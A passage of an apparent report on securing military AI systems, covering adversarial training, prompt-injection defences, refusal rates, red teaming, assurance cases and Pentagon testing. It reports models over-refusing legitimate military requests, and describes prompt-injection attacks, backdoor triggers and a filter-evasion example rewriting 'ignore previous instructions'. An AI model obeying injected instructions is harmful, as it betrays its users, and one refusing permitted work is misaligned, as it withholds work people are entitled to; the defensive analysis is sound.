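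Owners may not use this freedom to skip steps or accept "unmanageable risks", and they must document deviations for the authorising official and track remaining risks until they close them. But DoD gives the official no numerical threshold for judging whether a deviation is too large. The two American methods could complement each other, with the risk category setting how strong the protection must be and the tailoring guide helping engineers find controls that work for AI.

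### Britain's supplier profiles

Britain's Ministry of Defence also relies largely on judgement. In 2023, it began replacing one-off security accreditation with Secure by Design, under which project teams manage cyber risk from the first plans until the system leaves service. The senior responsible owner, the official accountable for the project, is also accountable for its cyber risk throughout, but has no formula like the high-water mark for setting the required level of security.

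The ministry does use fixed levels for its suppliers. It assesses the cyber risk of each contract and assigns a risk profile, and Defence Standard 05-138 lists the controls a supplier needs for that profile. The 2024 edition has four profiles, from level 0 to level 3. A contract to print recruiting posters could get a low level, while the contract to train C's tracking model would probably get a high one.

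A supplier profile is narrower than the American risk category. It covers how well a company protects itself and the ministry's information, which matters greatly for theft and poisoning. It does not show whether the finished tracker will follow a patterned lorry or turn towards a bus, and even a company with the highest profile could deliver a fragile model. C's project team would have to set the drone's requirements separately.

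Suppliers at least know what they have to do, because each profile has a list of controls. The American attributes are less specific. "Control access" could mean requiring a password or posting two armed guards, and the sponsor has to say which.

### The method after the joint requirements process

The endorsement was compulsory only for systems that went through the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System, the Pentagon's shared process for approving military requirements. Each service now runs its own process, according to *Operationalizing Cyber Survivability Through Requirements Decomposition* (Coen and Benn, 2026), a study of the US Marine Corps. The Marines still use the method's risk category and ten attributes, and a Pentagon testing office still helps programmes apply the endorsement, according to *Operational Resilience in Cyberspace*, from the Office of the Under Secretary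 of War for Research and Engineering.

The study covers what happens after a sponsor chooses the attributes. Both authors work at the Marine Corps Tactical Systems Support Activity, whose cyber testers kept finding requirements documents that named the attributes without breaking them down into anything testers could measure. The Joint Staff's analysts had seen a similar problem. "When we see the attributes copied word-by-word, we worry," Andress told SIGNAL.

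From September 2024 to April 2025, the testers met programme offices, engineers and Pentagon officials to develop a guidebook. For each attribute, it lists specifications that a programme can adapt, ways to verify them and measures of success. One specification requires a system to be able to shed functions that are not critical to its mission or safety. The adapted version requires the system to do so automatically, in a set order, within five seconds of detecting a critical overload or a verified cyber attack. Each programme sets such numbers itself, since five seconds might be quick for a radio and far too slow for C in its final approach.

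Coen and Benn tried a draft of the guidebook on one Marine Corps platform. The platform was in category 3, and its sponsor chose seven attributes, the most the Joint Staff suggests for that category. The programme adapted 90% of its cyber specifications and 82% of its verification methods from the guidebook, with an average of eight methods per specification. Programme offices reported less confusion about what the attributes meant.

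Those percentages show that engineers found the guidebook usable, but not that the platform became harder to attack. The trial covered a single platform early in its development, and Coen and Benn acknowledge that nobody has yet observed the guidebook's effect on the platform's survivability or lifetime cost. They expected the Marine Corps to publish the guidebook in June 2026.

Their example specifications cover networks and conventional software. An AI programme could use the same approach but would have to write some specifications of its own. For B, a sponsor might require the classifier to find at least 80% of vehicles under ordinary camouflage nets in footage its developers have never seen. A contractor would learn more about the protection B needs from that requirement than from the number 4.

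## What protection costs in mission performance

Mission performance is how well and how fast a system does its military task, including under attack. Protection can make a system worse at that task. A more secure version of system B, the vehicle classifier, might be slower or miss more ordinary trucks. But people who object to security for this reason often consider only how the system performs when nobody is attacking it.

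On this definition, security and performance partly overlap. A classifier that finds every uncovered truck but misses one that an enemy has covered with a patterned net does not perform well in war. The Joint Staff has made cyber survivability a performance requirement, so it sees "no need to add security as a fourth factor" alongside cost, schedule and performance.

A defence can raise or lower performance under attack. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) gives results for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on office tasks such as banking and booking travel, with an attacker's instructions hidden in the material it read. Without a defence, the model completed 61% of the tasks. It completed 70% when the software repeated the user's request to it as it worked, but only 32% when a separate program looked for hidden instructions. Some failures were unavoidable because the attacker's text had replaced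 information the task needed, such as the details of a bill.

The conflict between security and performance is real when a defence makes the system worse on days without an attack.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training, the most widely studied defence against evasion, trains a model on deliberately altered inputs. In ordinary training, software shows the model a picture, measures its error and adjusts the weights to reduce that error. In adversarial training, the software first searches for the alteration, within a size limit, that increases the error most, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered picture.

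If x is a picture, y its correct label and L the error, ordinary training makes the average of L(x, y) as small as possible. Adversarial training does the same for the worst case:

average of [ maximum over allowed δ of L(x + δ, y) ]

where δ is the alteration. The search has to be repeated throughout training, which makes training slower, and the method may also need more data.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) found that training a model on images altered to fool it can improve its accuracy on unaltered images when there are few training examples, most clearly with handwritten digits. The benefit shrank as the number of examples grew, and eventually became a loss.

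Training a model to resist attack can lower its accuracy on ordinary inputs, as an invented task shows. A model has to sort inputs into two classes using one strong clue, which is right 95% of the time, and many faint clues, each only slightly better than a guess. The faint clues together give more than 99% accuracy, so ordinary training relies on them. But an attacker who can shift every clue slightly can reverse all the faint ones, though not the strong one. A model that uses only the faint clues is then right less than 1% of the time, while one that uses only the strong clue is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

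For this task, Tsipras and colleagues proved that a model with an error rate of d on ordinary inputs can be right at most 19d of the time under attack. A model that is 99% accurate on ordinary inputs can therefore reach at most 19% under attack, and one that is 96% accurate can reach at most 76%. Lowering ordinary accuracy from 99% to 95% makes it possible to gain 76 points under attack. In B's case, the strong clue might be a truck's outline, and the faint clues might be slight textures in its paint.

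Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the error under attack into ordinary error and "boundary error". Boundary error is the share of inputs that the model gets right but that lie so close to the dividing line between classes that a small alteration could push them across. Their training method reduces both, and engineers can adjust the trade-off by choosing how much weight to give each. The balance matters because a more robust classifier can be useless. In an extreme case where the classes alternate in very narrow stripes, a perfect classifier makes no ordinary errors but is always wrong under attack. A classifier that gives the same answer every time is wrong only half the time under attack, but it is also wrong half the time without one.

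In this early theory, Tsipras and colleagues showed that a trade-off can exist by choosing a task for which no model could be both highly accurate and robust. The result does not mean that every task has one. People can recognise a truck despite tiny changes to a picture, so a classifier that is both highly accurate and robust may be possible for B.

### The accuracy cost today

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. The table shows the average drop in performance relative to an ordinary model of the same or a similar design. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of tiny pictures in 10 and 100 categories, and ImageNet has larger pictures in 1,000 categories.

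| Pictures | Alteration allowed | Accuracy lost on ordinary pictures | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A small total change across the picture | 3.5 points | 76% |
| CIFAR-10 | Up to 8 of 255 brightness levels at every point | 7.6 points | 53% |
| ImageNet | Up to 4 of 255 levels at every point | 8.5 points | 47% |
| CIFAR-100 | Up to 8 of 255 levels at every point | 17.5 points | 32% |

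The most robust ImageNet model classified 78.8% of ordinary pictures correctly and 62.1% under attack, while the best ordinary model of any design reached 91% on ordinary pictures. Hardening now reduces accuracy less than it used to. The average accuracy of hardened models on ordinary ImageNet pictures rose from 63% for those published in 2019 to 77% for those from 2024. The comparison includes no hardened models from after 2024, so it misses any later progress. About half the comparisons also pair models of similar rather than identical design, because nobody had published a figure for an exact match.

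These attacks make faint changes across a whole picture, whereas an enemy of B would have to put something on the truck. In *ARMOR*, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) tested a case closer to B's, in which a detector looks for cars from above and attackers put printed patches on their roofs. With only 780 training pictures of the street, adversarial training was unstable and gave bad results, so they instead blacked out the background in some training pictures and placed patches of random noise on the cars.

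The table shows the detector's average confidence that a car is present. Detectors usually report an object when confidence exceeds 0.50.

| Condition | Ordinary detector | Hardened detector |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Digital patch designed on a different model | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| Digital patch designed against the detector itself | 0.14 | 0.62 |
| Printed patch on a real car | 0.38 | 0.75 |
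| Motion blur, no patch | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Motion blur, printed patch | 0.23 | 0.59 |

In clear pictures, the hardened detector loses only 0.04 in confidence, which rarely matters because its confidence stays far above 0.50. The loss is much larger under motion blur, where its confidence averages 0.65 and varies widely, so it probably misses some cars that the ordinary detector would find. Wang and colleagues suspect that the hardened detector depends more on the appearance of the car itself, which blur changes. They ran the blur test with three palm-sized toy cars, so the exact figures may not hold for real traffic. B's owners would still need to measure this loss on moving trucks and in bad weather, since a test on clear pictures could miss most of it.

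The benefit is also less certain than the table suggests. When Wang and colleagues varied the patch design, the most effective one reduced the hardened detector's confidence to 0.48, just below the usual threshold.

### Delay, weight and false alarms

Some defences add delay by running the model on many slightly altered copies of each frame and combining the answers. Wang and colleagues rejected one such method as impractical because it needs thousands of runs per frame. If each run took 10 milliseconds, a thousand runs would take 10 seconds. System B's analysts could wait that long for a report on a parked lorry. System C, the attack drone, would travel 300 metres in that time at 30 metres per second.

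Small platforms also have little room for extra equipment. *Enhancing Cybersecurity and Cyber Resiliency of Weapon Systems* (Snyder and Heitzenrater, 2024), a RAND study for the US Air Force, lists weight, heat and delay among the limits on changing a weapon's computers, but gives no figures. Wang and colleagues give figures for a detector small enough for a drone, which takes up 5 megabytes, compared with 241 for the large detector. With ordinary training, the small detector's average confidence on cars without patches was 0.66, compared with 0.96 for the large one. The hardened version of the small detector scored 0.68 both without a patch and with one designed against the large detector. Confidence scores from different designs are not strictly comparable, but the lower confidence in this test seems to come from the small size rather than the hardening.

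False alarms can use up the time that a defence was meant to save. In one trial, Wang and colleagues ended the detector's training with pictures whose backgrounds were blacked out, and it began to label many other objects as cars. Its score for telling cars from everything else fell from 1.00 to 0.64. A final stage of training that included complete pictures restored the score, so this drop in performance was avoidable.

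False alarms are a bigger problem when real attacks are rare. Suppose system A, the supply assistant, reads 1,000 e-mails a day and two contain hidden instructions. A detector that catches both but wrongly flags 2% of the others would produce about 20 false alarms a day. About ten out of eleven warnings would be false, and the clerk might stop reading them.

Defences can also block legitimate work. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested AI assistants on more realistic tasks that may require changing the plan partway through. Every defence added to GPT-4o sharply reduced how many tasks it completed. The best defended system, Meta SecAlign, completed about 80% of the tasks in an older test but only 53% in the new one. The defences stopped most attacks, but partly by blocking useful work as well.

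### Updates, refusals and workarounds

Isolating a network makes it harder to attack but slows updates, because somebody has to check each new file and carry it across. Even a short delay can matter. In the earlier example of a captured C drone, replacing the tracking model every four weeks kept C ahead of enemy engineers, who needed six weeks to develop an attack against it. If isolation stretches the interval to seven weeks, the enemy could have a working attack for the last week before each replacement.

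Language models also refuse some legitimate requests. Developers train them to decline requests that might help someone do harm, but soldiers have lawful reasons to ask about weapons and terrorist tactics. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 31 public models on 221 requests written by US Army veterans. Refusal rates ranged from 26% to 98% across the models. Grok 4.1 Fast refused 42% of the requests when it answered directly and 83% when it reasoned first. The veterans chose requests that a model was likely to refuse, so these rates don't represent everyday use. The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which builds military models and so has an interest in showing that general ones are unsuitable.

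Refusals were much rarer with a different set of questions. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark unrelated to the car detector, asked 21 models 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. No model refused more than 1.7% of them. The researchers had checked the questions to avoid violent content, which probably kept the rate down. The few refusals tended to concern serious matters, such as whom troops may engage and how they must treat detainees. A's clerk would seldom be refused when ordering brakes, but might be when ordering explosives.

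People who find a control too slow may work around it. If A rejects a request, a clerk could paste it into a chatbot on a personal phone, where the military cannot protect the information. The control would then reduce both performance and security. How often this happens is hard to measure because people have good reason not to report their own workarounds. Staff may also improvise when they lack a suitable tool. Snyder and Heitzenrater found that Air Force teams assigned to defend weapon systems had largely devised their own methods. Their most common tool was built for ordinary computer networks and could not monitor some parts of the weapons.

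### Choosing between two classifiers

Suppose B's owners can choose between an ordinary classifier and a hardened one. The ordinary classifier is right 95% of the time on clean inputs and 20% under attack. The hardened one is right 88% and 60% of the time. If a share q of the inputs is under attack, their overall accuracy is:

ordinary: 0.95(1 − q) + 0.20q

hardened: 0.88(1 − q) + 0.60q

Hardening lowers accuracy by 7 percentage points on clean inputs and raises it by 40 points on attacked ones. If q is the share of inputs under attack, the hardened and unhardened classifiers are equally accurate when 0.07(1 − q) = 0.40q, which gives a q of about 15%. Above that share, the hardened classifier is more accurate.

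An error under attack is likely to do more harm than an ordinary one, because the enemy chooses which vehicles to hide. If it does five times as much harm, the break-even point is where 0.07(1 − q) = 5 × 0.40q, which gives a q of about 3.4%.

If the enemy can see which classifier is in use and then decide how often to attack it, the owners would be making a mistake if they chose the ordinary classifier based on last year's records, in which 1% of inputs were under attack.

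An attack lowers the ordinary classifier's chance of being right by 75 points and the hardened one's by 28. Suppose the enemy compares that gain with the trouble of preparing a vehicle, which can be expressed in the same points. If the enemy can prepare every vehicle, the results are:

| Trouble of preparing a vehicle | Accuracy of ordinary classifier | Accuracy of hardened classifier |
|---|---|---|
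| Less than 28 points | 20%: enemy always attacks | 60%: enemy always attacks |
| Between 28 and 75 points | 20%: enemy always attacks | 88%: enemy never attacks |
| More than 75 points | 95%: enemy never attacks | 88%: enemy never attacks |

The ordinary classifier is the better choice only when attacks take so much effort that the enemy would not attempt them even against a weak defence. If attacks are worth the effort against the ordinary classifier but not against the hardened one, hardening prevents them altogether. The hardened classifier's records would then show no attacks, and a new owner might wrongly conclude that the hardening was unnecessary.

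Real enemies are less predictable. They may not know which classifier B uses, or may save the attack for one important day. They may also have only enough material for a tenth of their vehicles. In that case, the ordinary classifier would be right 87.5% of the time overall and the hardened one 85.2%. But if that tenth were missile launchers, the hardened classifier would still be the better choice because it would find three times as many of them.

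The owners could also keep both classifiers and switch to the hardened one in a crisis, but they would have to test and update two models, and they might switch too late. If they ran both at once and showed analysts anything that either found, they wouldn't need to predict the attack, but they would need more computing power and get more false alarms.

### Ways to ease the trade-off

Owners can often protect a system by changing what surrounds the model, which may leave its accuracy on ordinary inputs intact.

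A pattern that fools a camera may not affect radar, so a second kind of sensor can help if the software combines the data well. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five programs that combine camera and radar data for self-driving cars. Blurring or distorting the camera image severely reduced their performance even when the radar data was intact, because the programs relied heavily on the camera's rich detail. Tampering with the radar data did less damage. The researchers recommend continually estimating how reliable each sensor is and checking whether the sensors agree. They simulated attacks on one sensor at a time, but an enemy may be able to fool two at once. A second sensor would also add weight to C.

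Separating critical functions limits how much one attack can disable. Snyder and Heitzenrater propose that every function essential to the mission or to safety should have a backup that the same attack is unlikely to affect. An identical spare does not qualify, because a flaw in one copy is also in the other. C could instead carry a simple tracker that follows movement, alongside the trained model that recognises a vehicle's appearance. The drawbacks are the cost of building two different systems and the need to decide which to trust when they disagree. A backup also does not help if an intruder controls the drone with valid commands, since every part would be working normally. Snyder and Heitzenrater considered it too early to write a military standard for this kind of separation.

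Limits on what a system may do can stop attacks that nobody recognises. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) tested an AI assistant on seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the core program that controls what other software can do). When the assistant could call any function, attacks succeeded in 48% of 747 cases. When the kernel allowed the assistant only the functions assigned to it, the rate fell to 7%. The model was given the same list of functions in both tests, so the improvement came from the limits rather than better judgement by the model.

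Somebody has to set those limits in advance, and the limits may block legitimate work. *AutoDojo* (2026) measured how much useful work AI assistants lost to defences when there was no attack. Progent, which restricts the tools an assistant may use, reduced useful work by up to seven percentage points. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but caused the largest loss on four of the five models tested. Limits also cannot stop an attack that needs only permitted actions. If A may draft orders, a hidden instruction can still put the wrong supplier in a draft. Limits would do almost nothing for B, which already has little authority and can do harm just by missing a truck.

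A fallback mode is a simpler way of working that a system switches to when something goes wrong. B could hand the video back to the analysts, and C could break off and fly to empty ground. Nobody can list every failure of a complex system, so Snyder and Heitzenrater recommend defining the acceptable states and designing controls that keep the system within them. For C, the acceptable states might include staying inside an approved area and following only objects that move like a lorry.

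The enemy may trigger the fallback deliberately. If smoke always makes C break off, the enemy has a cheap and complete defence against it. A less sensitive trigger would waste fewer drones but allow more misdirected ones to continue. Some attacks on C would not trigger the fallback at all, such as one that diverted it to a bus moving at a lorry's speed inside the approved area.

### Adding security late

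All of these measures are easier to include in a new design than to add to a finished one. The Joint Staff warns that programmes which neglect security early may later have to remove risky functions or add complex and "potentially performance-robbing" protection. The warning does not quantify how much performance any system has lost.

The danger is plausible because, as Snyder and Heitzenrater explain, a system's basic structure is settled early and can be expensive or impossible to change later. If C's owners discovered after production started that its processor could not keep the tracking model secret, a protected processor might need more power and a heavier battery, which would shorten the drone's range. At the design stage, engineers could have saved the weight elsewhere or chosen a larger frame. The study draws on policy, published research and the researchers' own assessments, so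 it supports designing security in early but does not show how much performance this would save.

The Joint Staff also expects that addressing security early will reduce a weapon's total lifetime cost, although it may add work before fielding. Snyder and Heitzenrater found that the Air Force still relied too heavily on adding security controls after the design was complete.

The military buys A's language model ready-made, so it has less influence over A's design and inherits the model's flaws. It can still decide early what A may read and do, and keep a way for clerks to order parts without A.

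## Showing that the level has been reached and still holds

A contract can require system C, the attack drone, to install only updates that carry its owner's digital signature, a code that proves who issued a file. An inspector can confirm that the drone checks for the signature. But if six contractors share the laptop that holds the signing key, anyone who steals it can sign a tampered tracking model, and every drone will accept it. C would then have the required control but still be vulnerable to the attacker it is supposed to withstand.

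An assessor can confirm whether a control is in place by checking records and settings. Evidence that an enemy would fail is always incomplete, because it requires predicting what hostile people could do.

### What each kind of evidence can show

| Evidence | What people do | What it can show about C | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document review | Assessors read designs, settings and records | The update check exists and somebody is responsible for it | Ways round the check |
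| Penetration testing | Specialists try to break in, within an agreed scope | Particular routes into the ground equipment | Anything outside the scope, such as a patterned lorry |
| Red team | A team plays a particular enemy and pursues that enemy's goal | Whether several small weaknesses add up to a diverted drone, and whether anyone notices | Whatever the team lacks the time, skill or permission to try |
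| Operational test | Ordinary troops use the system in realistic conditions | Whether they can complete the mission, including under attack | Rare failures and enemy methods nobody knows about |
| Assurance case | The owners set out a structured argument with evidence | Whether the evidence supports the claim | Assumptions that nobody questioned |

The Pentagon already has a six-phase process for ordinary cyber testing. It starts with understanding the requirements and mapping what an attacker could reach, continues with owners and testers searching for vulnerabilities together, and ends with a team that plays the enemy. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) found no equivalent for AI beyond isolated searches for vulnerabilities.

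Operational tests matter because, as the think tank CNAS (2025) warned, technical measures may not correlate directly with performance in operations. If system B, the vehicle classifier, misses one more frame in ten, the analysts may lose nothing, because each truck appears in many frames. But its score could also stay the same while the vehicles it misses are all missile launchers, which would be a serious loss for the analysts.

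### Three hundred trials without a failure

Suppose testers show B a random sample of 300 vehicles from the conditions it will meet, and it finds every one. If B's true failure rate is p, the chance of finding all 300 is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. For a failure rate of 1%, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. So either the rate is below about 1%, or the testers got a lucky result that happens less than one time in twenty. Statisticians describe this as 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%.

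If n trials produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. Showing a rate below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. One failure in 300 trials raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%, and a test plan that allows one failure needs 473 trials to keep the limit at 1%.

The trials have to be independent. At 30 frames per second, 300 frames of the same truck last ten seconds and amount to little more than one trial. The trials also have to represent the conditions of use, so testing on 300 vehicles filmed in summer reveals little about how well the system works in snow. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from the Pentagon's AI office and two research organisations, notes that testing AI can require more data than anyone can feasibly collect.

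### An opponent who looks for the failure

Random trials measure how often B fails when nobody is trying to make it fail. Suppose there are 10,000 ways to drape a net over a truck, and B misses the truck in 20 of them, a failure rate of 0.2%. A test of 300 random drapings has a slightly better than even chance of finding no failures. An enemy with a stolen copy of B would need about 500 random attempts on average to find one of the 20, which a computer could simulate quickly. If the enemy then draped every truck that way, B's failure rate would be 100%, even though the test result was correct.

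Random trials are even less use against a backdoor. If no test vehicle carries the trigger, even a million trials will find nothing.

Testers can imitate a real enemy more closely by using adaptive attacks, in which they study the defence and change the attack to get round it. Suppose system A, the supply assistant, has a filter that blocks e-mails containing the words "ignore previous instructions". The attacks in a fixed set of old texts might all fail. A tester who knew about the filter would write the same instruction in Polish, or disguise it as a delivery note.

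When an adaptive attack succeeds, the owners learn that a failing case exists and how much effort it took to find. They can compare that effort with the resources of the attacker they planned for. If three testers divert C in two weeks for $20,000, then C, whatever its controls, does not withstand RAND's OC3 class of attacker, which has ten professionals and $1 million.

When the testers fail, the owners learn much less. The formula for random trials applies to teams of attackers if the teams are independent and typical of the enemy's. After one team fails, the 95% upper confidence limit on the next team's chance of success is 95%, so the owners have learned almost nothing. After three failed teams the limit is 63%, and after ten it is 26%. Lowering it to 1% would take about 300 failed teams, more than any programme can hire.

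Success rates from such tests also need careful interpretation. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines when the rates from AI red teaming can count as measurements of a system's safety, and notes that the term now covers a very wide range of practices. If one team sends A 40 prepared texts and another spends a month improving a single text, their success rates are not comparable.

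### Assurance cases

Because failed attacks prove so little, owners also need reasons to believe that an attack would not work. Kapusta and colleagues define an assurance case as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a claim about the system is true. For C, the claim might be that an enemy who captures a drone cannot use it to divert the others. The argument could have four parts:

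1. Every drone runs the model that the testers examined. Evidence: technicians loaded tampered files and the drones rejected them.
2. Patterned vehicles rarely divert the tracker. Evidence: flights against testers who had a full copy of the model.
3. A diverted drone cannot leave the approved area. Evidence: trials of the independent device that brings it down.
4. The owners replace the model every four weeks, and enemy engineers need six to develop an attack. Evidence: update records and an intelligence estimate.

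If updates slip to every seven weeks, anyone reading the case can see that the fourth part no longer holds. The reader can also see that it rests partly on a guess about the enemy.

Assurance cases can expose gaps between specialists' reviews. Kapusta and colleagues describe a robot that passes two separate reviews. The penetration testers look for familiar software flaws and the safety board checks the mechanical parts, but neither group considers whether a patch placed in front of the camera could make the robot move dangerously.

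The method can fail because the people who write the case usually want the system approved. They may collect evidence for each part of the argument and never look for a missing part. In the example, nobody has mentioned the laptop with the signing key. An independent reviewer should therefore try to break the argument, as a red team tries to break the system.

### What American weapons testers have found

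In fiscal years 2012 and 2013, Pentagon testers found roughly 400 vulnerabilities in weapon programmes. A total like this is hard to interpret because it depends on both how vulnerable the weapons were and how hard the testers looked.

The Pentagon's independent test office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), now reports whether each system it can assess is survivable. In DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), six of 12 systems were survivable, two were partially survivable and four were not, mainly because of cyber weaknesses. Over the previous nine years, the office had rated 40 of 132 systems survivable, or 30%. The rise to 50% may not be a real improvement, because the 95% confidence interval for 12 systems runs from about 21% to 79% and the office did not choose them at random.

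The office often lacked the evidence to judge. It considered testing fully adequate in only 16 of 26 evaluations. The limitations it listed included networks and subsystems that cyber testers were not allowed to test. A good result from such a test covers only part of the system, and an attacker could target the rest.

The report's summary figures do not separate AI-enabled systems from the rest. On AI, DOT&E mostly describes what testers still need: people with expertise in software integration and data analysis to measure the performance and risk of AI-enabled systems, and credible simulated ranges for testing autonomous systems. In *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, DTE&A, the Pentagon's separate office for testing during development, likewise considers many AI components difficult to test comprehensively.

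DOT&E has also lost many of its staff. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut its civilian posts from 126, 20 of them vacant, to 30, as reported in Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The number had risen to 45 by January 2026, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit by GAO, Congress's watchdog. GAO's table starts from 89 posts rather than 126, possibly because it leaves out directorates the reorganisation abolished.

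The cuts fell unevenly. The unit that runs cyber assessments went from ten posts to five, then back to nine. But the office lost its directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Staff also reported a shortage of expertise in electronic warfare, which includes the jamming C was designed to survive.

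The list of programmes the office watches shrank from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, partly because some had finished testing or the Pentagon had cancelled them. By February 2026 the list included only 15 of the roughly 110 programmes on a fast-track route for new weapons, so an AI weapon bought that way could easily reach troops without the office's scrutiny.

Hegseth defended the wider policy of faster buying by saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". The argument has some merit, because troops who wait two years for a thoroughly tested drone have to fight without it. But staff told GAO that the cuts make weapons more likely to arrive with undocumented shortfalls. Nobody has confirmed a case, but that is weak reassurance because fewer people are looking for them.

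### DARPA's SABER programme

DARPA started SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) to build the kind of AI red team the military lacks. The program aims to replace laboratory results with evidence from realistic operations, according to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025).

The plan covers 24 months, according to SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*. After four months of preparation, a red team spends nine months attacking a self-driving ground vehicle and nine months attacking a drone, then writes up its methods. The team may combine physical tricks, attacks on the model, computer intrusion and electronic warfare. In the drone exercise, for example, it could cut off the human operator and then feed false data to the software that takes over, which is very close to the threat C faces.

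Each exercise has four experiments. The first sets a baseline for the red team's effectiveness, R, and the later ones aim to raise it by 10%, 20% and 40%. Bastian, who manages the programme, gives the formula:

R = 1/(θ₁P + θ₂T + θ₃C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without one. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, each on a standard scale, and the three weights θ add up to one. If the vehicle averages 20 kilometres an hour normally and 10 under attack, P is 0.5. With T at 0.6, C at 0.4 and equal weights, R is 2.

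A 40% improvement would raise R to 2.8. The team could achieve this without slowing the vehicle any further, by cutting the time and cost of the same attack by 43%. That is still useful to know, because more enemies could carry out a cheaper attack, but the owners should look at P, T and C separately. Bastian also calls 1/R a proxy for security risk, but 1/R falls as attacks become cheaper, faster and more damaging, so a lower value would mean a higher risk.

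SABER will not help with A, because it excludes language models (DARPA, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, 2025). It concentrates on models that recognise and classify things, as B and C do.

No results are public as of early December 2026. BAE Systems has a $3.9 million contract for the programme, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*. The software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract only in May, so the main findings may not arrive until 2027 or 2028.

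### How a level lapses

Test results describe a particular system, use and enemy at a particular time. Four kinds of event can make them out of date:

| Event | Example | What to check again |
|---|---|---|
| The model changes | The vendor replaces A's language model | How often hidden instructions succeed |
| The use changes | An artillery unit starts aiming at B's boxes | The required level itself, then all the evidence |
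| The enemy improves | Enemy troops capture a C drone intact | Tests that assumed the attacker had no copy |
| A control fails | B's analysts stop checking unflagged frames | Every claim that relied on those checks |

After any of these events, the system may be as secure as before, but its owners no longer have good reason to believe it. Kapusta and colleagues recommend repeating the validation at regular intervals and after particular events. Regular checks are needed because some events, such as a discovery by an enemy, happen without the owners' knowledge.

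Frequent updates make it difficult to show that a system has reached its security level and still meets it. Sofia and colleagues describe a "lifecycle paradox", in which forces buy military hardware over decades but need to update the AI models on it within hours or days. C's owners replace its tracking model every four weeks. If a full field test takes six weeks, each model will leave service before its test ends.

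The owners could instead keep every attack that has ever worked on C and run them all against each new model, which might take two days. They could save the full test for major changes and a few fixed dates each year. The short test would catch the return of an old weakness but could not find a new one, so passing only the short test should support a weaker claim in the assurance case.

### When cryptography weakens

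A control can also weaken even if the system hasn't changed. Much of cryptography relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, so a single discovery could at once weaken every system that uses the same algorithm.

Governments already plan for one such change, the arrival of quantum computers powerful enough to break widely used algorithms. The National Security Agency has a plan, CNSA 2.0, to move American national security systems to "post-quantum" algorithms, designed to resist such computers. In Britain, the NCSC's 2025 guidance sets 2035 as the target for completing the same move. A mathematical discovery that breaks an algorithm might come with much less warning.

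Suppose researchers announce a weakness in some widely used signature algorithms but do not name them, so that criminals cannot exploit it. C may rely on one of these algorithms to check its updates. Testers had assumed that forging a signature was practically impossible, and that assumption would now be doubtful, even for a drone that passed every test the week before. The drone's software would be unchanged, and reviewers checking the documents would still find the control in place. The assumption might have been false for years if a hostile state had found the weakness earlier and kept quiet.

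C's owners could not immediately tell whether the weakness affected them. They could prepare for such an announcement by listing every place where the drone, its radio and its update system use cryptography, and working out how to replace each algorithm. A's vendor could probably switch algorithms in its cloud without the clerks noticing, but C's owners might have to recall the drones. Post-quantum methods, which often use much longer keys and signatures, might also run poorly on the drones' processor.

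Switching also does not protect information that an enemy has already collected. If someone recorded B's encrypted video last year and later learns to decrypt it, they can see where the drones flew. The owners should plan for the possibility that old routes may become known.

### Continuous monitoring

In September 2025 the Department of War (2025) announced a Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct to replace a process that it criticised for relying on static checklists and "snapshot in time" assessments. In the construct's five phases, engineers design security in from the start, build the system, test it before full operation, switch on automated monitoring when they deploy it, and then watch it through live dashboards and alerts. Its ten principles include automation, a focus on the most critical controls, cyber survivability and testing based on real threats. A system is meant to keep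 its authorisation for as long as monitoring shows that its risk is acceptable.

Automatic checks should help with failed controls. If a technician opens a blocked connection on B's server, an automatic check could raise an alert within minutes, whereas an annual inspection might miss it for months. Automatic checks also suit A, whose cloud servers are always online, but they suit C less well because a drone in a crate or under jamming cannot report to a dashboard.

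Monitoring detects only what it has been set up to measure. A net could hide a column of trucks from B while the server is fully patched and the dashboard shows no fault. B's owners would have to add their own checks, such as running a fixed set of test pictures through the model each morning to detect tampering and having analysts look at a random sample of unflagged video. Neither check would reliably expose a backdoor whose trigger the enemy was saving for a war.

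There is no good public evidence yet on whether the construct works. The announcement contains no trial results, and no published study compares systems under the new process with similar ones under the old. DOT&E's survivability ratings cannot show whether it works either, because they cover few systems and the office's staffing changed in the same year.

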